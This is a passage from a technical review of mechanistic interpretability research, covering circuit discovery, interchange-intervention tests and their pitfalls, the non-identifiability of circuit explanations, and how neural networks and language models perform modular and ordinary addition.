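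Causes are harder to identify when several operate together and each is enough to produce the effect. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither broke it. In a network, this is like an OR gate, a component that becomes active if either of two inputs is active, whereas an AND gate needs both.

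| Test | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs active, remove one | Stays on | Turns off |
| Both inputs inactive, restore one | Turns on | Stays off |

Most searches for circuits only remove parts of the network, so they tend to miss part of an OR gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine both tests in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to recover both kinds of gate. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection from a supposed OR gate had little effect, as expected. This is only modest support, because they also used a small effect on removal to pick out those connections. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous causes of this kind in large language models, where the effects of several components often add up.

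Also, when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't always cause the third. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, one component of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though changing the first doesn't change the output. A search that keeps only components that affect the output will therefore miss some of the steps by which the network computes its intermediate results.

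### A swap that succeeds through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping a direction can produce exactly the predicted output without finding anything the network normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three units. The first two units do nothing useful. The first equals x, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, though the output would change by twice its value if it were ever active. The third equals x and passes it on, so

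output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching the direction that combines the first two units equally also changes the output to 5. The sum of those two units is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the patch adds 2 to each unit.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
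| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the h₁ + h₂ direction patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first unit carries the information, and the second affects the output through a pathway that is dormant on every ordinary input. Both patches would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

The researchers found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the ordinary units of layer 8 have no effect on the layer's output, so a direction found there can have a large part that is disconnected from the output. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 47 per cent. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, patching reduced the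 logit difference by 13.5 per cent. Patching all of the layer's units together did not reduce it at all.

By comparison, a direction found in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) reversed 75 per cent of the predictions, and still reversed 63 per cent after the same removal. This is much better evidence that the network uses the direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions to be facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test for illusions rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, they take the third unit, which is the correct answer, remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, and patch what is left. The output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the correct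 answer looks like an illusion.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we stretch it back to full length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the test can't distinguish the third unit from the misleading direction in this network with either calculation. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in such a small network, since redescribing the units can make the misleading direction the natural one. They reply that in GPT-2, such a redescription would have to mix separate components.

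Wu and colleagues also object that patching the direction in layer 8's units reversed only about 4 per cent of predictions, which they take as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall of about 50 per cent in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, though, the average difference was about 3.5, so a reduction of 47 per cent takes the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The patch had a real effect, but that effect doesn't justify calling the direction the network's record of name position.

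The two groups agree more than their language suggests. Both find the information in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks that layer's ordinary units store it. A successful swap shows that a direction can control the output. To show that the network uses that direction, researchers also need evidence that the parts of it that affect the output vary on ordinary inputs.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

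Researchers used to test each new method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make the results comparable. The benchmark uses four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic, and four main models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It scores a circuit by

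faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)],

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. Each method has to propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, so a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size. The benchmark then measures how far faithfulness strays from 1 across those sizes, with 0 as the best result. On the name task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03.

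Exact patching, which patches every connection individually, was the best method there but scored a poor 0.49 on another small model, Qwen 2.5. The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. On that network, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than random ordering would, while a faster approximation did well. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many.

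The other part tests whether methods can find a particular variable, and usually scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. For example, 17 + 25 involves carrying a 1 and 30 + 47 does not. If researchers replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search matched such predictions 66 per cent of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1, but did no better than chance in Gemma 2. It did much better on multiple-choice questions, reaching 96 per cent in Gemma's best layer when the variable was the position of the right answer in the list. The low scores for carrying don't prove that the models add without it, because the researchers looked at only two positions in the prompt.

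Distributed alignment search performed best overall, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual units. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search, because it trains directly on the score that the benchmark measures, though on different examples.

Small differences on such a benchmark may also be due to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds error margins to these scores and finds that the data do not support some apparent differences between methods. In the simplest version, estimating a score to within ε with 95 per cent confidence requires

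number of swaps ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²).

That is about 740 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,400 for a margin of 1 point. The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the score looks good needs wider margins, which Asiaee also provides. Adding more swaps does not help if they are the wrong kind. In the sum of three numbers, a million sources that raise x, y and z by the same amount would give a very precise score but would not show which two the network adds first.

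Well-known circuits have become a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system may reproduce a circuit from memory without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads in GPT-2's name circuit and refers to the published work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic.

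### Networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to test. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then cut each model down to the parts it needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in code. The resulting circuits were small enough for a person to follow connection by connection.

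Fewer connections make redundant causes easier to find. If a unit has four incoming connections, a researcher can test all 16 combinations of keeping or removing them, which is impossible with several hundred connections. But setting more weights to zero made the models less capable for their size, and Gao's group struggled to keep the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit verified in such a model is also only a hypothesis about an ordinary model, which may do the same task differently.

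## Can several different mechanisms pass the same tests?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Researchers now ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that the evidence and criteria in use allow only one explanation. Behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's rewards, because a reward function and its exact opposite can fit the same choices. Tests that change a network's internal states are stricter, but many explanations can still pass them.

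### Every circuit in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al.) examines networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. The first example network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two layers of three units each between the inputs and the output.

The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 had perfect accuracy. The researchers then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. An interpretation passed if every gate's value followed correctly from the values of the units feeding it. Each circuit had 535.8 passing interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

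They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- At least one, but not both: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).
- Only A, or only B: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

For each algorithm, the researchers searched for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values, and tested each mapping by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 mappings with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

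Two explanations can both be true if they answer different questions, as explanations at different Marr levels do. The researchers therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

An invented network shows how two algorithms can pass the same tests. Its first layer has units for "A or B", "not both" and a copy of A. In the second layer, the "only A" unit turns on when all three are on, and the "only B" unit turns on when the first two are on and the copy of A is off. The output is on if either second-layer unit is on.

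| A, B | A or B | Not both | Copy of A | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the values of the "A or B" and "not both" units from one run into another always produces the output that the first algorithm predicts. For example, copying "A or B" from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) changes the output to 1. Copying the values of units in the second layer matches the second algorithm just as perfectly. The two explanations are incompatible by the researchers' definition, yet both describe something the network does. They conflict only if someone offers one of them as the complete account of how the network computes XOR.

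The number of interpretations also overstates how much they differ. For one circuit in a similar network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations. They fall into six groups of four, and all four in a group give each unit the same value on any given input. For instance, the output unit is fed by two units, P and Q. In one interpretation it computes "not P", and in another it computes "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. But the six groups give some units different values on the same input, and this circuit was only one of 59 perfect circuits in that network.

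### Larger networks and other kinds of training

Wider networks had far more explanations. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number they found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts that started from circuits are underestimates, because they included only circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

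Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Training on some inputs more often than others produced more circuits. Even networks with random weights had several explanations if they happened to compute a gate.

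The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it.

None of these networks is a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a language model can also have several faithful circuits with little overlap for one task. The proof relies on many different sets of connections having nearly the same total effect. Suppose four connections raise the right answer's score by 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 3. The connections worth 3 and 1 form one circuit with a total of 4, and the two worth 2 form another with the same total and no shared connections. A model with millions of connections has many such matching sets.

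But the network in this example normally uses all four connections to produce the answer, and each circuit leaves out half of them. Each circuit would fail a test of completeness, because the network still answers correctly when that circuit is removed. Both pass the faithfulness test because faithfulness alone is a weak requirement.

In other cases a network may really have several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research on Meta's Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produce the same answer at the same time. A correct explanation would have to include all of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of units in ordinary language models. It reports that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

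A model may also handle different versions of a task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with different grammar. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and for some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's variant. Two circuits for "the same task" may therefore correctly explain different behaviour.

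### Three kinds of test on one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that many candidates pass the usual tests. A 2026 series of blog posts called "Which Circuit is it?" investigated whether further tests could be used to choose between them. The series again used a small network trained on XOR and found several circuits with perfect accuracy. It focused on the two best, numbered 34 and 44, which keep different units.

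| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs on slightly noisy inputs | Too close to call |
| Outputs on distant inputs, such as (0, 10) | Too close to call |
| Changing units inside the circuit to normal values | 34 slightly better |
| Changing units inside the circuit to extreme values | Most candidates pass |
| Changing units outside the circuit to normal values | Both pass |
| Changing units outside the circuit to extreme values | All candidates fail |
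| Sufficiency and necessity | Several candidates get perfect scores |
| Completeness and independence | 34 better than all others |

Different tests of the outputs favoured different circuits. Near the input (0, 0), circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's exact output more closely, but circuit 34 more often gave the same final answer of 0 or 1 as the network. In a second network, trained with almost no noise in its inputs, circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on distant inputs. Some circuits gave better answers than the whole network on certain noisy inputs, so agreeing with the network and computing XOR correctly are different standards.

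The intervention tests compared how the whole network and the circuit responded to the same change. Extreme changes revealed little because units in this network level off at large inputs, so very different circuits end up in the same state. Extreme changes made outside the circuit affected the output whichever circuit was chosen, so no circuit was fully insulated from the rest of the network.

The last four tests, in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treat the whole circuit as one component. They run the network on two inputs and move activations between the runs. A circuit is sufficient if restoring its activations brings back the original answer, and necessary if disrupting those activations removes that answer. It is complete if restoring only the units outside it does not bring the answer back, and independent if disrupting only those units leaves the answer intact. Circuit 34 scored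 highest on both completeness and independence.

This is a reason to prefer circuit 34, but the completeness and independence tests favour circuits that leave little out. The whole network passes both trivially, because nothing lies outside it. The tests also did not settle which connections belong to the circuit, because several versions of circuit 34 with the same units but different connections all scored the same.

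### Matching an algorithm to a network that does not run it

The XOR researchers matched each variable to particular units. Other researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and then convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the conversion an alignment map. It has to be reversible, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated it may be. They prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

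- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues defend these assumptions as reasonable. They prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if computations use unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

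For example, suppose a network sums x, y and z by adding y and z first, but a researcher believes that it adds x and y first. Since every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from them, calculate x + y = 3 itself, and output this as a coordinate. The researcher then replaces that coordinate with 4 + 5 = 9, taken from a run on (4, 5, 9). When the map converts the coordinates back into activations, it can produce ones that make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The swap succeeds although the network never calculated x + y.

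The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could train one. They compared maps that leave the units unchanged, linear maps that combine units in weighted sums, and nonlinear maps that are themselves neural networks. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. With linear maps, the researchers could find the two comparisons well in early layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

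They also used the task of choosing the right name, with an algorithm that records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the maps must have done it themselves, much as a powerful probe can learn a property that the network does not compute. Comparing a trained network with random ones, as researchers now do for probes, would reveal this problem.

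Another check is to test a map on new material. When the researchers tried one on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, which supports their view that a useful map has to generalise. However, nonlinear maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher has to decide what counts as new. Some matches were hard to learn at all. On the task with four items, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited size of their nonlinear maps.

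One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the score with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as it should if the map were finding something the model had learned. But limiting the map to weighted sums assumes that the network stores the variable in a form that weighted sums can recover. If the network stores it in a more complicated way, a linear search may miss an algorithm that the network runs. A successful linear match can't by itself confirm this assumption.

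The hypothesis that models store information linearly has some independent support, since the next layer can easily use whatever a linear map or linear probe finds. But the next layer's units can also combine several weighted sums into something nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition that the Pythia results favour linear storage.

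### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities and make identical predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* therefore suggests that researchers might accept several explanations of a network if they want only to predict or control it. Having several incompatible explanations is a problem if they want to understand how the network works.

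Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think prediction and control probably require identifiability. Success on one test supports a wider conclusion only if we can rule out explanations that would pass that test but fail later. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail under distribution shift. The comparison with mechanics does not answer this objection, because the two forms of mechanics agree on every prediction, while rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions tried so far.

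Some researchers would choose the simplest explanation. In the XOR networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest circuit it contains. A stricter proposal requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give causal evidence that any part it leaves out doesn't matter. This would exclude the two circuits that each used half of the four connections.

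Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, but improving one score may worsen another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models on six tasks. Circuits built from whole attention heads and blocks of units were consistent within a task, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy on most tasks. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much. Circuits built from individual units were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

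### Reporting a circuit as an estimate

To find a circuit, researchers commonly patch each connection, average the effects over many inputs and keep the connections with the largest averages. The circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers should also report how much the estimate varies.

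In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. With a popular approximation that is fast enough for larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 new datasets from each original one, picking examples at random and allowing repeats, and found a circuit for each dataset. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

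J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one of them).

Two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 have 32 distinct connections between them, so their index is 18/32, or 0.56. The average index across three models and three tasks was also 0.56. It rose to about 0.8 when the researchers generated fresh examples or rephrased the prompts instead.

The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. One task required Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to name a later year than the one in the prompt. With one set of options, the researchers found a circuit of 28 connections that disagreed with the model on 19 per cent of inputs. When they averaged the effects differently and used different replacement activations, they found a circuit of 10 connections that disagreed on 20 per cent. The two circuits had only three connections in common, giving an index of 0.086.

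Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Instability may come from small samples or crude approximations, and better methods could reduce it. The circuits from the redrawn datasets also disagreed with the models on 44 per cent of inputs on average, so most of the variation was among explanations less accurate than the excellent ones found in the XOR networks.

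They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. This test would detect circuits that depend on a few lucky examples, but a stable circuit may not be the only one that works. A program that always selected the first of the 85 XOR circuits would have a perfect index of 1 and never reveal the other 84. The index also treats all connections alike, so a circuit with a stable core could have a low index because its less important connections kept changing.

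### Limiting the claim to what the intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what quantity they measured, which interventions they used, and which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, two explanations of a network may be indistinguishable under one set of interventions and easy to tell apart under another.

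They sort claims into three levels, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may claim that the two are associated. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that they affect refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, because another pathway might have the same effect. The third level concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it answered.

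Joshi and colleagues consider claims of the third kind largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Uniqueness is harder to establish because it requires ruling out every other pathway.

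They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For instance, they took "encodes" as a strong causal claim, though some authors may use it to mean only that a probe can read the information.

How far researchers need to narrow down the possible mechanisms depends on what they want to do. To sort activations into two classes, they can use coordinates that are mixtures of the true ones, provided a straight boundary still separates the classes. To steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, they may need only the group of directions related to a concept. To change one fact without disturbing others, they have to identify the individual element that stores it.

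## How do neural networks add numbers, and do they report it correctly?

Addition is a useful test case because everyone knows the right answer, so the only open question is how a network arrives at it. Researchers understand this process best in small networks trained on addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves 3. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7.

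### Adding angles

One way to work out 7 + 8 on a clock is to add angles. The hours are 30° apart, so measured from 12, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

A network can store each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine of its angle for how far up the point is and the sine for how far to the right. It can then find the point for the sum by multiplying and adding these values:

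cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 210° and 240°, the cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This is the 3 o'clock point, at the far right of the circle. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point, so 3 scores 1, 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

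*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported that a one-layer transformer had learned this method for addition modulo 113. With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next takes 14 steps round one circle and 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps round the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total. An answer that is one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, a total of about −2.

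The researchers found these five frequencies in the outputs and also in the weights that turn the hidden units' activations into scores, which consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those frequencies. When they combined the activations as those weights do, the sine and cosine of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network uses the sine and cosine of a + b and doesn't just contain them.

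The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon got all of them right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on those then rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did on its training examples without the five frequencies. From about pass 1,400 it did steadily worse without them, so it was already replacing memorised answers with the circles. For most of that time, its ordinary results stayed flat even though its mechanism was changing.

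### Using the midpoint instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in networks of nearly the same design, trained on addition modulo 59. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. Fixed attention can add two numbers' activations but can't multiply them, so it can't carry out the clock's formulas.

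The network can find the midpoint between two points on the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the straight line through the centre from 45° to 225°. Each possible answer therefore has its own line, and the network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name.

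Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the two inputs. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is 0.68 to the left of the centre and 0.68 below it, so up = −0.68 and right = −0.68. A pair of ordinary units can find the absolute value of a number, written |x|, because one unit can output x when it is positive and the other can output −x when x is negative. One version of the algorithm then calculates

new up = |up| − |right| = 0.68 − 0.68 = 0

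new right = (|up + right| − |up − right|) / √2 = 1.37 / 1.41 = 0.97

which points to 3 o'clock. The formulas double angles only approximately, and the trained network uses a more complicated version, but the principle is the same.

The new point is 0.97 from the centre instead of 1, because the midpoint lies inside the circle. The further apart two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the score for the right answer:

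| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Right answer | Its score with the clock | Its score with the pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 12 + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 + 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one needn't be on another. When the researchers left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while the ordinary network got every sum right.

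Both networks get nearly every answer right, so Zhong and colleagues measured two things on which the algorithms differ. The first was whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, as it does in the pizza column of the table. On a scale from 0 (the score depends only on that distance) to 1 (the distance is irrelevant), the fixed-attention network got 0.17 and the ordinary one got 0.85.

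They also measured how the scores change when either input's point moves slightly. In the pizza algorithm, the two effects should match, because moving either point by the same amount moves the midpoint equally. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The average similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

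When only one circle of the fixed-attention network was kept, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as support for it.

The researchers then trained networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention showed the signs of the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention showed the signs of the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two groups. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged the numbers on circles, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

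### One algorithm or two?

Circles appear in different kinds of networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition that found them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric formulas in a network that generates a picture of the answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one general strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces one calculation with several smaller ones. For example, 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 1 to 12 with both remainders is 3.

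The theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors, so it doesn't apply to 59 or 113, which are prime. Each circle in a network still narrows down the answer by giving high scores to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. The right answer is in the high-scoring group on every circle, while a wrong answer usually isn't. The researchers prove that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

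This claim is about the general strategy, which networks could carry out through different steps. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a search procedure that programmers can write with different ways of storing the data. A network that adds angles and one that uses midpoints could both follow it and still differ in how they compute the sum.

Several of the same researchers later argued that there is no such difference. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong's group had published. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to the next layer of units would lie on a circle. In the supposed clock network they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers also trained hundreds more networks and found that, in both designs, the pair of numbers that most activated each unit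 was usually on or near a = b, as expected if the units respond to midpoints. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The disc is good evidence against attention multiplying the inputs and passing on a finished sum. But the two networks do differ, as the earlier measurements showed, in how their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. A network could start from midpoints and then use its many units to even out the scores, so that its outputs look like a clock's. Nanda's group found the sine and cosine of a + b after the hidden units, which is equally consistent with this possibility and with a clock. Part of the dispute is therefore over how much two calculations must differ to count as different algorithms.

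### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, only a small part of which is sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They used activation patching to find a circuit for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". When they set everything outside the circuit to its average value, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the models' performance across the four basic operations, measured by the score of the right answer.

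In the later layers, about 200 units per layer were enough to get most answers right. The researchers' main claim is that many of these units respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Suppose another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers between 100 and 160. Each rule allows many answers, but only 158 fits all three. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the prompts that activated a unit overlapped enough with those the rule predicted.

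They then switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other prompts. Switching off units for several rules that applied to a prompt did much more damage than switching off the same number of units for rules that did not apply. General disruption from switching off units would not explain these differences.

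The account explains mistakes less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rule units applied on average to the sums the model got wrong, although the researchers had expected that errors might come from too few rules applying. The units' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those sums, so the failures seem to come from weak rules rather than missing ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a mechanism closer to the clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they studied on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that these models represent a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this representation a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral.

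In 36 + 59, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324° on the circle that repeats every 10. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, or 95. An error of 10° would shift the answer by almost 3 on this circle, but by only about 0.3 on the circle that repeats every 10. A network with slightly inaccurate angles could therefore use the circle that repeats every 10 for the last digit and the other for the approximate size.

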